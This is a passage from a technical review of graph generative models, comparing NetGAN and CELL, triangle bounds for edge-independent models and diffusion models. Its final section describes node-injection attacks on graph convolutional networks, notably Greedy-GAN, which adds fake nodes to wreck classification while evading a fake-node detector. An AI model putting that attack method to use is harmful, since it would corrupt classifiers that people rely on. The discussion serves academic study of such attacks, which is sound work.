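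The models differ much more on Citeseer. CELL produced 106 triangles, about as many as the 108 that remained when Rendsburg and colleagues kept 56 per cent of the edges and rewired the rest at random. CELL therefore reproduced no more triangles than copying the same share of edges would preserve, while NetGAN produced more than three times as many. CELL's AUC is also nine points lower, more than sampling error can explain. On the political blogs, CELL's triangle count is closer to the original than NetGAN's.

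Rendsburg and colleagues attribute such differences to the two training procedures, which may suit different networks. That is plausible, but it means removing the GAN can change the result considerably. The case for CELL as a faster substitute is strong on Cora-ML but weak on Citeseer.

### Low rank is not enough

If low rank alone explained the generalisation, other low-rank approximations of the network should also work. Rendsburg and colleagues tried five. Four use squared error (the Frobenius norm), the sum of squared differences between the approximation and the target over all cells. The fifth uses CELL's cross-entropy loss but limits the rank of the step probabilities instead of the logits. The table gives the results for Cora-ML at overlaps of 52 to 57 per cent.

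| Low-rank table | Loss | Rank | Triangles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacency matrix | Squared error | 1,600 | 444 | 0.561 |
| Modularity matrix (edges beyond those expected from the degrees) | Squared error | 1,600 | 437 | 0.557 |
| Step probabilities | Squared error | 1,600 | 558 | 0.709 |
| Normalised Laplacian (the adjacency matrix rescaled by degree) | Squared error | 2,520 | 691 | 0.800 |
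| Step probabilities | Cross-entropy | 950 | 1,388 | 0.950 |
| Logits (CELL) | Cross-entropy | 9 | 1,396 | 0.938 |

Three of the four squared-error models made fewer triangles than partial rewiring, which left 623. Both cross-entropy models did about as well as NetGAN. The loss function therefore seems to matter at least as much as the rank. Rendsburg and colleagues say the same but leave the reason to future work.

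One possible reason is that the losses treat hidden edges differently. During training, a hidden edge looks like any other non-edge. Squared error directly penalizes the model for giving it any weight, whereas cross-entropy only requires high probabilities on the known edges and doesn't constrain where the remaining probability goes. But the cross-entropy models also force every probability to be positive and every row to sum to 1, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

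On Web-Edu, the squared-error approximation of the step probabilities matched the original's triangle count better than NetGAN or CELL did. It produced 2,692 triangles, more than twice as many as either, compared with 4,491 in the original. However, its AUC was 0.862, much lower than theirs.

The logits mainly save computation. Without them, the cross-entropy model needs about 5.3 million numbers for Cora-ML and takes 73 seconds instead of 21. However, its AUC is higher than CELL's on four of the five networks, including RT-GOP, where it scores 0.874, well above both CELL and NetGAN.

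The logits can have such a low rank because the softmax exponentiates them. For example, if the nodes lie on a line and the step from *k* to *l* has a logit of −(*k* − *l*)², each logit equals −*k*² + 2*kl* − *l*². This is a sum of three products, so the table of logits has rank 3 however many nodes there are. After the softmax, most of the probability in row *k* is on nodes near *k*, and the table has full rank. A few numbers per node can therefore describe a preference for nearby nodes that would otherwise take thousands.

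### What walk length does

In the derivation of CELL, the walks matter only through their step counts, so their length can affect only how often they leave each node. If ρ<sub>k</sub> is the share of steps that leave node *k* and *d*<sub>k</sub> is its degree, the objective becomes

$$-\sum_{k,l} \frac{\rho_k}{d_k}\, A_{kl}\,\log P^*_{kl}$$

NetGAN picks the first node of each training walk uniformly, so node 3 in the six-person network has a weight of 1/6 (0.167) if every walk has one step. The weight rises to 0.194 with two steps and 0.212 with 15, close to its long-run value of 3/14 (0.214). Short walks give too much weight to people with few acquaintances, and longer walks reduce this bias.

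One-step walks therefore lose nothing if the starting nodes have the right probabilities. A user can also set the weights directly, for instance by giving particular nodes more weight to preserve their neighbourhoods.

Rendsburg and colleagues use this result to explain *Can NetGAN be improved on short random walks?*, a study by Jalilifard and colleagues. The study sampled 100 walks from each node to rank nodes by how densely connected their surroundings were, then started NetGAN's training walks only from the top-ranked nodes. The table compares the average AUC for these starting nodes with that for random ones.

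| Walk length | Batch size | AUC, random starts | AUC, dense starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 19 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Jalilifard and colleagues argue that walks from dense regions carry more information. The explanation from node weights is that starting in dense regions only shifts weight towards nodes with many neighbours, as longer walks do anyway. If so, the benefit should fade as walks get longer. It does, and for walks of length greater than six, random starts were slightly better.

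The study cannot confirm the explanation, however, because it increased the batch size (the number of walks per training update) along with the walk length, and it found that larger batches also improve results. It also used a single connected component of 303 nodes from Cora-ML. The usual version of the data has no component of that size, since all but 185 of its 2,995 papers are in the largest component. A direct test would train NetGAN on one-step walks that start at each node in proportion to its degree, but neither paper reports such a test.

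### Networks in which only short edges are plausible

Assigning probability to a non-edge raises CELL's loss because it leaves less for real edges, and the increase is the same whether the two nodes are almost neighbours or at opposite ends of the network. Rendsburg and colleagues therefore expected CELL to do poorly on networks where many edges are impossible. They tested it on a network of points on a plane, in which an edge joins any two points closer than a fixed distance.

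| Network | Average edge length | Characteristic path length | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 8.97 | 2,319 |
| NetGAN | 0.41 | 3.54 | 895 |
| CELL | 0.50 | 4.01 | 1,144 |
| Local CELL | 0.21 | 5.92 | 1,088 |

The edge length for the generated networks includes only edges that are not in the original. Both NetGAN and CELL created long shortcuts across the plane that more than halved the distances between nodes. A road network generated this way would contain roads between distant towns that bypass everything in between.

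Local CELL adds a term to the loss to discourage long edges, using the number of steps between two nodes in the original network as a stand-in for their distance. Its new edges were roughly half as long as NetGAN's. The printed formula cannot have produced this result, because it applies the extra term only to pairs that already share an edge. Those pairs are all one step apart, so the term would only double the original loss. The intended term probably covers all pairs within a few steps of each other.

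*On RKHS Choices for Assessing Graph Generators via Kernel Stein Statistics* (2022) provides some independent support. It used statistical tests that should reject a perfect generator 5 per cent of the time. When CELL imitated networks that link nearby points, nearly every version of the test based on common neighbours rejected its output at least 10 per cent of the time. The rate was around 5 per cent for a second type of network, but the settings used made that network an Erdős–Rényi network, which is very easy to imitate.

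### Is CELL equivalent to NetGAN?

The derivation assumes a simpler NetGAN with unbiased walks, whereas the published version uses biased ones. Rendsburg and colleagues also use unbiased walks in their NetGAN experiments. Biased walks do not generally cross all edges equally often, so the adjacency matrix would be the wrong limit. One-step walks would also lose information, because each biased step depends on the previous node as well as the current one.

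Dropping the memory also limits what the model can represent. The rank limit in NetGAN applies separately to each state of the memory, and the final counts combine steps taken in many states. An average of many low-rank models can represent patterns that no single one of them can. The experiment with two noise numbers showed that the memory's initial state influences which communities a walk visits, so the model does behave differently in different states. This might help explain why NetGAN did so much better on Citeseer, although nobody has tested it.

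The argument for equivalence therefore rests partly on similar results, and later comparisons are mixed. *AgraSSt* (2022), which introduced a test for graph generators, trained CELL and NetGAN on networks from a known exponential random graph model. Across four tests at the 5 per cent level, the rejection rates were 5 to 12 per cent for CELL and 13 to 81 per cent for NetGAN. NetGAN's edge density was about right, so the tests must have detected other differences. CELL was clearly closer to the true model here, though a program that copied its training network would presumably pass such tests too.

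Tüzen and colleagues again found a large gap between CELL and NetGAN on Citeseer. CELL's graphs had only 9 per cent as many triangles as the original at an input overlap of about 55 per cent, while NetGAN's had 102 per cent at an overlap of 34 per cent. Part of the gap may come from the data, because they ran CELL on the whole network but NetGAN only on the largest connected component, which has 64 per cent of the papers. On Cora-ML, where the largest component has 94 per cent of the papers, the triangle counts were much closer, at 40 per cent of the original for CELL and 49 per cent for NetGAN.

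On the Amazon Photo network, two networks generated by CELL shared about 38 per cent of their edges, compared with nearly 90 per cent for NetGAN. CELL's networks also had about the right proportion of edges between communities. This suggests that adversarial training or the sampled walks caused NetGAN's near-identical outputs, since CELL uses neither. CELL also ran on the network of 13,752 products, where NetGAN ran out of memory. It ran out of memory on the network of 89,250 images, probably because the softmax needs a logit for each of about 8 billion ordered pairs of images.

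### Low rank or early stopping

In *On the Power of Edge Independent Graph Models*, Chanpuriya, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2021) questioned whether low rank is what prevents CELL from memorising the original network. They proved that a rank of 2Δ + 1 is enough to reproduce any network almost exactly, where Δ is the network's largest degree.

Their proof numbers the nodes and constructs a polynomial for each one. The polynomial has the same positive value at the numbers of the node's neighbours and is negative at all the others. It must change sign twice around each neighbour, so degree 2Δ is sufficient, and such a polynomial has 2Δ + 1 coefficients. Using the polynomials' values as logits and multiplying them all by a very large number makes the softmax divide nearly all the probability equally among the neighbours.

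Chanpuriya and colleagues infer that CELL's good link prediction may come mostly from incomplete training. The theorem alone does not establish this for the published experiments, because CELL used rank 9 on Cora-ML, where the largest degree is 238 and the guarantee therefore begins at rank 477. The construction also uses numbers as large as 2,810<sup>476</sup>, which ordinary training is unlikely to find. In their own experiments, Chanpuriya and colleagues typically chose ranks of 16 or 32 so that CELL could reach an overlap of 75 per cent, which suggests that smaller ranks restrict copying in practice.

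But the results of Rendsburg and colleagues cannot rule out early stopping as a cause. They chose a rank for each network that allowed the desired overlap and also stopped training when CELL reached that overlap. To separate the effects of rank and early stopping, one could compare a low-rank model trained to completion with a high-rank model stopped early at the same overlap.

Later studies have mostly used CELL alongside NetGAN, not in place of it. *SaGess* (2023) and *SteinGen* (2024) use both as baselines that learn from a single network. *GraphDCA* set the rank to 9 and stopped training at an overlap of 50 per cent or after 300 iterations. The rank needed to reach a given overlap varies between networks, so a fixed rank and an iteration limit could leave some networks below 50 per cent.

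## Theory: limits on networks whose edges are drawn independently

NetGAN and CELL learn their scores differently, but both turn them into a network by drawing edges almost independently. In 2021, Chanpuriya and colleagues proved that every model with independent edges faces a trade-off between producing many triangles and producing varied networks. They used the theorem to explain why NetGAN and CELL produce too few triangles. On Cora-ML, however, the theorem allows far more triangles than either model produces, so the shortfall there must have another cause.

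### Edge independence and sample overlap

An edge-independent model assigns a probability *P*<sub>ij</sub> to each pair of nodes and joins each pair independently with that probability. The Erdős–Rényi and stochastic block models are edge-independent.

Such a model can produce a network with any number of triangles. If *P*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 for every edge of Cora-ML and 0 for every other pair, the model reproduces all of Cora-ML's triangles, but it also returns Cora-ML every time. Chanpuriya and colleagues therefore measure how similar a model's networks are to one another. The sample overlap is the expected number of edges that two independent draws share, divided by the expected number of edges in one draw. Both draws contain the edge between *i* and *j* with probability *P*<sub>ij</sub>², so

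$$V = \sum_{i<j} P_{ij}, \qquad Ov = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i<j} P_{ij}^2$$

Suppose a model of the six-person network gives each of the seven real edges a probability of 0.8 and each of the other eight pairs a probability of 0.175. The model then produces seven edges on average, the same number as the original. The squared probabilities add up to 4.725, and dividing by seven gives a sample overlap of 0.675, while the input overlap is 0.8 on average. The two measures can be much further apart, as they were for NetGAN on the Amazon Photo network.

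### The triangle bound

The theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{triangles}] \le \frac{\sqrt{2}}{3}\,(Ov \cdot V)^{3/2}$$

The proof uses the eigenvalues of the probability matrix *P*, which are the numbers λ for which *Px* = λ*x* for some non-zero vector *x*. For a symmetric matrix, the squares of the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the squared entries, and the cubes of the eigenvalues add up to the sum of *P*<sub>ij</sub>*P*<sub>jk</sub>*P*<sub>ki</sub> over all *i*, *j* and *k*.

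1. Each pair of nodes has two cells in the matrix, so Σλ² = 2·*Ov*·*V*.
2. Because the edges are independent, nodes *i*, *j* and *k* form a triangle with probability *P*<sub>ij</sub>*P*<sub>jk</sub>*P*<sub>ki</sub>. The sum of cubes counts each triangle six times, once for every starting node and direction, so the expected number of triangles is Σλ³/6.
3. If λ<sub>1</sub> is the eigenvalue furthest from zero, then Σλ³ ≤ |λ<sub>1</sub>|·Σλ².
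4. Since λ<sub>1</sub>² is one of the terms in Σλ², |λ<sub>1</sub>| is at most the square root of that sum. Therefore Σλ³ ≤ (2·*Ov*·*V*)<sup>3/2</sup>, and dividing by six gives the bound.

The model of the six-person network produces 1.8 triangles on average, and the bound is 4.8. An Erdős–Rényi network the size of Cora-ML has about 30 expected triangles, which is within 0.1 per cent of its bound.

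When the overlap is 1, the bound is close to the number of triangles in a clique, a group of nodes all joined to one another. For 7,981 edges, the bound is about 336,000 triangles, and a clique of 127 nodes has 8,001 edges and 333,375 triangles. Real networks have far fewer triangles than a clique with the same number of edges, so at this overlap the bound does not prevent a model from matching their triangle counts.

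Chanpuriya and colleagues prove similar bounds for longer cycles and for the clustering coefficient. For example, the expected number of squares (cycles of four nodes) is at most (*Ov*·*V*)²/2.

### Large sparse networks

In many large networks, the numbers of edges and triangles grow roughly in proportion to the number of nodes *n*. The bound grows with (*Ov*·*n*)<sup>3/2</sup>, so a model can match the triangle count only if its sample overlap *Ov* is at least of the order of *n*<sup>−1/3</sup>. An Erdős–Rényi network with the same number of edges has a much smaller overlap, of the order of 1/*n*. Models with highly varied output therefore fall further short of the triangle count as networks grow. A network with 1,000 times as many nodes as Cora-ML, but the same average degree and number of triangles per node, would need a sample overlap of at least 0.004, about 2,000 times that of the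 Erdős–Rényi model.

But the required overlap also shrinks towards zero as the network grows, so a model that keeps a fixed share of the original edges, as NetGAN does under its overlap stopping rule, moves further from the limit.

The limit is much stricter if no node has many edges. When every expected degree is at most *c*, λ<sub>1</sub> is also at most *c*, and the third step of the proof gives a bound of *c*·*Ov*·*V*/3. For example, a network of separate triangles has one edge and a third of a triangle per node. An edge-independent model that matches these numbers and keeps every expected degree at or below 2 needs a sample overlap of at least 0.5, however large the network is.

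### Applying the bound to Cora-ML

For Cora-ML's 2,814 triangles and 7,981 edges, the bound requires

$$Ov \ge \frac{(3 \times 2{,}814/\sqrt{2})^{2/3}}{7{,}981} \approx \frac{329}{7{,}981} \approx 0.041$$

The NetGAN experiments measured input overlap, which sets a minimum for the sample overlap. If a model reproduces 52 per cent of the original edges on average, the mean of *P*<sub>ij</sub> over those edges is 0.52. A mean of squares is at least the square of the mean, so the mean of *P*<sub>ij</sub>² over those edges is at least 0.27. Pairs outside the original network can only add to the sum of squares. Since the generated network also has 7,981 edges, the sample overlap is at least 0.27, more than six times the minimum set by the bound.

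At that overlap, the bound allows about 47,000 triangles, while NetGAN produced 1,588. The third step of the proof gives a tighter limit, but neither limit explains the shortfall, because even the tighter one is never below about 4,100 triangles. This follows from the largest eigenvalue being at least the average expected degree, which is 5.7.

In the Cora-ML experiments by Rendsburg and colleagues, every model made too few triangles and none averaged more than 6,880 squares, compared with 14,268 in the original. The theorem does not show that this underestimation was unavoidable at the overlaps in those experiments. The original's square count requires a sample overlap of only 0.021, even less than its triangle count does. Chanpuriya and colleagues, however, cite these experiments and write that the theorem shows the underestimation to be "inherent to all edge independent models".

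An edge-independent model can match Cora-ML's triangle count with very little overlap between samples, though its graphs would look nothing like a citation network. Suppose the model always includes one fixed clique of 27 nodes, which has 351 edges and 2,925 triangles, and places the other 7,630 edges at random. Its overlap is then about 0.046, just above the minimum.

The table applies the same calculation to other networks, using the counts that Chanpuriya and colleagues published in 2023. The last column gives the square root of the minimum sample overlap. If the input overlap is above this value, the bound cannot rule out the original triangle count.

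| Network | Edges | Triangles | Minimum sample overlap | Bound irrelevant above this input overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 7,981 | 2,814 | 0.041 | 20% |
| Citeseer | 3,668 | 1,083 | 0.047 | 22% |
| Protein interactions | 37,841 | 91,461 | 0.089 | 30% |
| Web-Edu | 6,474 | 10,058 | 0.119 | 34% |
| Political blogs | 16,714 | 101,043 | 0.214 | 46% |
| One Facebook user's contacts | 2,514 | 10,740 | 0.320 | 57% |
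| *Les Misérables* characters | 254 | 467 | 0.391 | 63% |

The triangle counts for Citeseer, Web-Edu and the political blogs are higher than those in the NetGAN and CELL experiments, and lower counts would reduce the minimum. The bound matters most for small, dense social networks. On the *Les Misérables* network, a model that keeps half the edges may be unable to reach the original triangle count.

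The bound probably also does not explain why the degree-corrected block model makes too few triangles on Cora-ML. In a plain block model fitted to the observed densities, the average input overlap equals the sample overlap. If this roughly holds after degree correction, the model's sample overlap is about 0.11, again well above 0.041.

### How closely NetGAN fits the definition

NetGAN's edges are not strictly independent, because it draws a fixed number of them without replacement and gives every node at least one. Each edge drawn leaves one fewer place for the others. The one-edge minimum creates a stronger dependence for nodes with few possible partners. If a node has only two and is not joined to the first, it must be joined to the second. Chanpuriya and colleagues call the difference from independent sampling minor and analyse a version of CELL with independent draws.

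That is reasonable for a network with thousands of edges, although the theorem does not formally cover NetGAN. Competition for a fixed number of edges should, if anything, make triangles slightly rarer. The minimum sample overlap of 0.27 still holds without independence, because it depends only on how likely each edge is to appear.

### Simple models as baselines

Chanpuriya and colleagues also tested whether simple edge-independent models could do as well as CELL. Their odds product model gives each node a positive number, and the odds of an edge are the product of its two nodes' numbers. If two nodes have the numbers 0.5 and 0.2, the odds of an edge between them are 0.1, a probability of 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. They choose the numbers so that every node's expected degree matches its degree in the original network.

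To control the overlap, they mix these probabilities with the original adjacency matrix *A*:

$$\tilde{P} = (1-\omega)P + \omega A$$

At ω = 0 the model uses only the degrees, and at ω = 1 it reproduces the original network. A second version instead fixes all the edges of the highest-degree nodes. A simpler "linear" model mixes the original with an Erdős–Rényi network. The comparison also included a low-rank approximation of the adjacency matrix, with entries clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

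On seven networks, all the models tended to make too few triangles at low overlap. The odds product versions often did better than CELL on triangles, especially the version that keeps the edges of popular nodes fixed. CELL reproduced path lengths somewhat better. The low-rank approximation generally gave the best results when the overlap was extremely small.

These results also count against the claim that the shortfall is inherent to edge independence. If another edge-independent model produces more triangles than CELL at the same overlap, independence cannot be what limits CELL's triangle count.

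The baselines do not always do better. At an input overlap of 52 per cent on Cora-ML, the linear model would preserve only about 400 of the original triangles, as any random selection of edges would, and its other edges would add few new ones. CELL produced more than three times as many triangles at about the same overlap.

### Triangles among nodes with few edges

The model with the fixed clique matches the number of triangles but concentrates them in the clique, whereas real networks have many triangles among nodes with few edges. Seshadhri, Stolman and colleagues (2020) studied these low-degree triangles in *The impossibility of low rank representations for triangle-rich complex networks*. In their model, each node has one vector, and the probability of an edge is the inner product of its two nodes' vectors, with negative values set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. They proved that such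 a model can produce many low-degree triangles only if the number of dimensions grows almost in proportion to the number of nodes.

Their simplified proof assumes that all the vectors have the same length *L*. No inner product then exceeds *L*², so if every expected degree is at most *c*, the expected number of triangles is at most about *L*²*c*²*n*. To produce Δ triangles per node, the vectors must have a length of at least √Δ/*c*. But a space with few dimensions has little room for many long vectors that point in different directions. Many pairs would have large inner products, and the nodes would have too many edges. Working this out gives a minimum dimension of

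$$\frac{n\,\Delta^2}{c\,(\Delta^2 + c^4)}$$

The constants make this bound much weaker than it sounds. With one triangle per node and degrees of up to 10, the bound for a million nodes is only 10 dimensions. The general theorem, which allows vectors of different lengths, gives a minimum of about (Δ⁴/*c*⁹)·*n*/log² *n* dimensions. For the same values, this minimum exceeds 1 only once the network has roughly a trillion nodes.

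The experiments are therefore more relevant to real networks. Seshadhri and colleagues fitted 100-dimensional vectors to a network of physics co-authors and generated 100 networks from them. The generated networks had about the right total number of triangles, but too few among the lowest-degree nodes, by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Using node2vec vectors or other formulas for the edge probabilities, including softmax, also failed.

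Chanpuriya, Tsourakakis and colleagues (2020), in *Node Embeddings and Exact Low-Rank Representations of Complex Networks*, replied that the theorem depends on giving each node only one vector. With two vectors per node, one for each side of the inner product, three dimensions are enough for a network of separate cliques. Their construction places the nodes on a line, with the members of each clique very close together and different cliques more than 2 apart. The score for a pair at positions *x* and *y* is

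$$2 - (x-y)^2 = (2 - x^2)\cdot 1 + 1\cdot(-y^2) + 2x\cdot y$$

This is an inner product of two three-dimensional vectors. It is above 1 for two nodes in the same clique and below 0 for two nodes in different cliques, so clipping it to the range from 0 to 1 gives probabilities of exactly 1 and 0.

Chanpuriya and colleagues also found exact representations of real networks by numerical optimisation. Cora and Citeseer needed 16 dimensions, PubMed 48 and the BlogCatalog social network 128. These examples refute the idea that a few dimensions cannot hold many triangles, but each representation memorises one network, with a sample overlap of 1. The researchers warned that perfect reconstruction may be a sign of overfitting.

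The theorem of Seshadhri and colleagues does not apply to NetGAN or CELL, because both use two projection matrices. It does not apply to GraphGAN's discriminator either, because the discriminator uses one vector per node but does not cut off the inner product at 0 and 1.

### What dependent edges allow

In 2023, Chanpuriya and colleagues extended the triangle bound to models whose edges depend on one another. They distinguish three levels of dependence: edge-independent, node-independent and fully dependent. In a node-independent model, each node first receives its own random vector, and the edges are independent once the vectors are known. VGAE is node-independent because it draws its node vectors at random, though they had called it edge-independent in 2021. A fully dependent model, which they call "arbitrarily dependent" in the 2024 conference version, can have any pattern of dependence.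 Examples are ERGM and GraphVAE, which draws a single random vector for the whole network.

For each level, they give an example that comes within a constant factor of the bound. The last column shows the expected number of triangles in these examples for 1,000 nodes and *p* = 0.01. All three have a sample overlap of 0.01 and an average of 4,995 edges.

| Level | Bound on expected triangles | Example that nearly reaches it | Triangles |
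|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-independent | *n*³*Ov*³/6 | Join each pair with probability *p* | 166 |
| Node-independent | *n*³*Ov*<sup>3/2</sup>/6 | Activate each node with probability √*p* and join all active nodes | 166,167 |
| Fully dependent | *n*³*Ov*/2 | Return a complete network with probability *p*, otherwise an empty one | 1,661,670 |

The first bound follows from the earlier theorem because *V* cannot exceed *Ov* times the number of pairs. This bound is simpler but weaker, and for Cora-ML it requires a sample overlap of only 0.009.

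For node-independent models, the proof bounds the probability of a triangle by the square root of the product of its three edge probabilities. If the edges were independent, the probability would equal the product itself. For fully dependent models, the proof uses only the fact that a triangle cannot be more probable than any of its edges.

To test the effect of dependence on real networks, Chanpuriya and colleagues built a simple model for each level of dependence, using the original network's maximal cliques (cliques that no further node can join). The models randomly keep edges from each clique, nodes from each clique, or whole cliques, then add other edges so that the expected degrees match those of the original. At a given overlap, the triangle count rose with the level of dependence, as the theory suggests.

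Even the edge-independent version generally made more triangles than CELL. It gives an edge a separate chance of being kept for every maximal clique that contains it. If each chance is 0.3, an edge in three cliques is kept with a probability of 0.66, so the model favours edges in dense areas. All three models reproduced path lengths and connectivity poorly. GraphVAE also matched the originals poorly at low overlap, even though its level of dependence has the loosest bound, so allowing dependence does not ensure that a model learns a useful form of it.

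Sample overlap is also a less reliable measure of variety when edges are dependent. A program that returned Cora-ML with its nodes renumbered at random would have a sample overlap of only 0.002 and exactly the right number of triangles, but it would always produce the same structure. Chanpuriya and colleagues (2021) suggest using the largest overlap over all possible renumberings. *Maximum edge overlap between independent random regular graphs* (2026) studies this quantity for random networks in which every node has the same degree.

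The simplest change to NetGAN would be to its final step, drawing the edges. Overlap between samples depends only on the individual edge probabilities, so a model could keep those probabilities and gain triangles by making neighbouring edges appear together. Bu, Yang and colleagues explore such models in *Edge Probability Graph Models Beyond Edge Independency* (2024). Rendsburg and colleagues had suggested drawing whole paths instead of single edges.

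### Independent edges in diffusion models

*When Edge Independence Fails* (Jamadandi, Keriven and Roumy, 2026) applies these ideas to diffusion models such as DiGress. It considers models in which renumbering the nodes does not change the probability of a network, a requirement that NetGAN does not have to meet. Every pair of nodes must then have the same edge probability, so a model with independent edges can only be Erdős–Rényi. Diffusion models that add noise to each edge separately therefore have to start generating from an Erdős–Rényi network.

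A GNN computes nearly the same representation for every node in a large Erdős–Rényi network. Jamadandi and colleagues prove that, unless node features distinguish the nodes, several standard GNNs predict almost the same edge probability for every pair, so the next network is again close to Erdős–Rényi. The proof covers a simplified version of the GNN in DiGress. In experiments with the full version, the predicted differences between nodes also nearly vanished at high noise.

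Their remedy is to give each node a random "sociability" *w* and join two nodes with probability 1 − exp(−*w*<sub>i</sub>*w*<sub>j</sub>), which makes the starting network node-independent under the 2023 hierarchy. They tested it on 100-node pieces of two real networks and divided each model's squared MMD from the test networks by that of the training networks. A score of 1 is good because it means the model's networks are as close to the test networks as the training networks are.

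| Model | Triangles | Clustering | Degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiGress without extra features | 14.8 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| DiGress with sociability | 2.3 | 2.1 | 10.5 |
| DiGress with 17 extra features | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

Sociability greatly improved the results for triangles and clustering but worsened those for degrees. The extra features, which include eigenvectors recalculated at every step, gave the best results on all three measures, even though generation still began with an Erdős–Rényi network. A model can therefore overcome the disadvantage of this starting point, but doing so requires more computation.

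## Attack experiments: adversarial generation against graph learners

Several attacks on graph learners borrow the GAN method of training a generator against a discriminator, but they seldom use NetGAN or GraphGAN. Greedy-GAN, AGA-GAN, GraphAttacker and StealGNN all train an attack against an opponent, but none uses either model. *Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Graph Embedding via GAN* (Chen, Zhang and Lin, 2020), which introduced AGA-GAN, discusses NetGAN and GraphGAN only as ways of learning node embeddings. *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (2018) also lists GraphGAN among embedding methods.

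NetGAN would be awkward to use in an attack. An attacker usually wants to make a few changes with a particular effect, but NetGAN regenerates the whole network and cannot add nodes or change their features.

### Injecting fake nodes: Greedy-GAN

Early attacks on GNNs changed the edges or features of existing nodes, which in a social network would mean breaking into other people's accounts. In *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) proposed adding fake nodes instead (node injection), since anyone can register an account. They are a different group from the one that developed GraphGAN.

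The attacks target the graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type of GNN. Each layer takes a weighted average of the features of a node and its neighbours, then multiplies the result by learned weights. The last layer gives the node a score for every category. With two layers, a fake node can affect the classification of any real node within two steps.

If *A* is the original adjacency matrix and *X* the table of node features, the attacked network is

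$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & B^T \\ B & C \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_{\text{fake}} \end{bmatrix}$$

The attacker chooses *B*, the edges between fake and real nodes, *C*, the edges among fake nodes, and the fake features. The damage to a set *S* of target nodes is

$$J = \sum_{i \in S} \Big( \max_k f_{ik} - f_{i y_i} \Big)$$

where *f*<sub>ik</sub> is the GCN's score for node *i* in category *k*, and *y*<sub>i</sub> is the node's correct category. The plain version of the attack, called Greedy, calculates how fast *J* would rise if each 0 in the fake edges and features increased slightly. It changes the most promising 0 in each table to a 1, then repeats the calculation. The attacker therefore needs full access to the trained GCN, as well as the correct categories of the targets.

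The printed formula for *J* has a flaw. If the GCN classifies a node correctly, the highest score is the correct category's own, so the difference is zero and stays zero under small changes. Greedy would then have no starting direction. The usual fix is to take the maximum over only the wrong categories, and the program presumably does this.

Greedy-GAN adds a discriminator *D*, a small neural network that estimates whether each node is real or fake from its features:

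$$\max_{B,\,C,\,X_{\text{fake}}} \; \min_D \; \big[\, J + c\,L(D(X'),Y) \,\big]$$

*Y* records which nodes are real, and *L* is the discriminator's classification error. The discriminator learns to reduce *L*, while the attack tries to raise both *J* and *L*. A larger *c* puts more weight on realistic features and less on damage. The attack alternates between 100 rounds of changes to the fake nodes and 10 updates to the discriminator. It edits the tables of fake edges and features directly, so it has no generator network or noise vector.

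*L* depends only on the features, so the discriminator never directly influences which edges the attack adds. Wang and colleagues rely on other evidence that the structure is realistic.

### What the discriminator costs and gains

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues attacked 100 randomly chosen papers in each of two citation networks, Cora (2,708 papers) and Citeseer (3,312). They added 2.5 per cent more nodes, with about 10 edges each. They tested two versions of the GCN. The "row-wise" version takes a plain average over neighbours, and the "symmetric" version gives less weight to neighbours with many edges. GradArgmax, an earlier method, chooses only the edges, so in this test its fake nodes have random features.

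| | Cora, row-wise | Cora, symmetric | Citeseer, row-wise | Citeseer, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 84% | 81% | 76% | 73% |
| Accuracy, random fake nodes | 77% | 79% | 68% | 69% |
| Accuracy, GradArgmax | 53% | 61% | 55% | 47% |
| Accuracy, Greedy | 8% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Accuracy, Greedy-GAN | 5% | 9% | 7% | 3% |
| Detection score, Greedy | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
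| Detection score, Greedy-GAN | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

The detection score is the F1 score of a separate classifier used to detect fake nodes. F1 combines the share of flagged nodes that are fake with the share of fake nodes that are flagged. A lower score means the fake nodes are harder to detect.

Wang and colleagues say that the discriminator makes the attack slightly less successful, but in this experiment Greedy-GAN did more damage than Greedy in two columns and less in the other two. They suggest that Greedy sometimes gets stuck, for example by repeatedly adding and removing the same edge. The discriminator's weakening effect is clearer in a much larger attack on all the test papers, with 5 per cent more nodes and 10,000 fake edges. Accuracy fell to between 2 and 16 per cent under Greedy and to between 7 and 25 per cent under Greedy-GAN, which never did more damage than Greedy.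 However, this attack is conspicuous, since the fake edges outnumber the real ones, and even random fake nodes reduced accuracy to between 34 and 51 per cent.

When the attacker wanted the GCN to assign the 100 papers to a chosen category, Greedy succeeded for 66 to 75 per cent of them and Greedy-GAN for 53 to 78 per cent. Attacks on one paper at a time used Greedy alone, because a discriminator would have memorised the only three fake nodes per target. The abstract gives a success rate of 90 per cent "on average" for these attacks, but the detailed results average between 80 and 84 per cent, and 90 per cent is the rate for the easiest category.

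The damage depends little on *c*. On Cora, accuracy stayed between 4 and 8 per cent for every tested value up to 10, and rose to 33 per cent only at 1,000. The main experiments used 0.1, which favours damage. The paper does not give detection scores for the other values, so it is unclear how much a larger *c* would improve realism.

The detection test is easy for the attacks to pass, because Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on randomly generated fake nodes and then applied it to the nodes from their attacks. A low detection score therefore means that Greedy-GAN's nodes don't look like random ones. A classifier trained on examples of Greedy-GAN's own output might find them much more easily.

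The evidence for realistic structure is weaker still. It consists of the fake nodes' degrees, which fall within the normal range, and the number of connected components (separate pieces of the network). In the attacks on 100 papers, Greedy and Greedy-GAN reduced the number of components from 78 to between 70 and 72 on Cora, and from 438 to between 401 and 420 on Citeseer. But a new edge changes this number only when it joins two components, so a fake paper could cite ten unrelated papers in the largest component without changing the count. Triangle counts and community densities, which Bojchevski and colleagues used to judge NetGAN, would be a harder test.

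The number of new edges is also large relative to the number of targets. On Cora, 68 fake nodes with 10 edges each add about 680 edges. If all of these went to the 100 target papers, each target would gain about seven edges, while the average Cora paper has only four.

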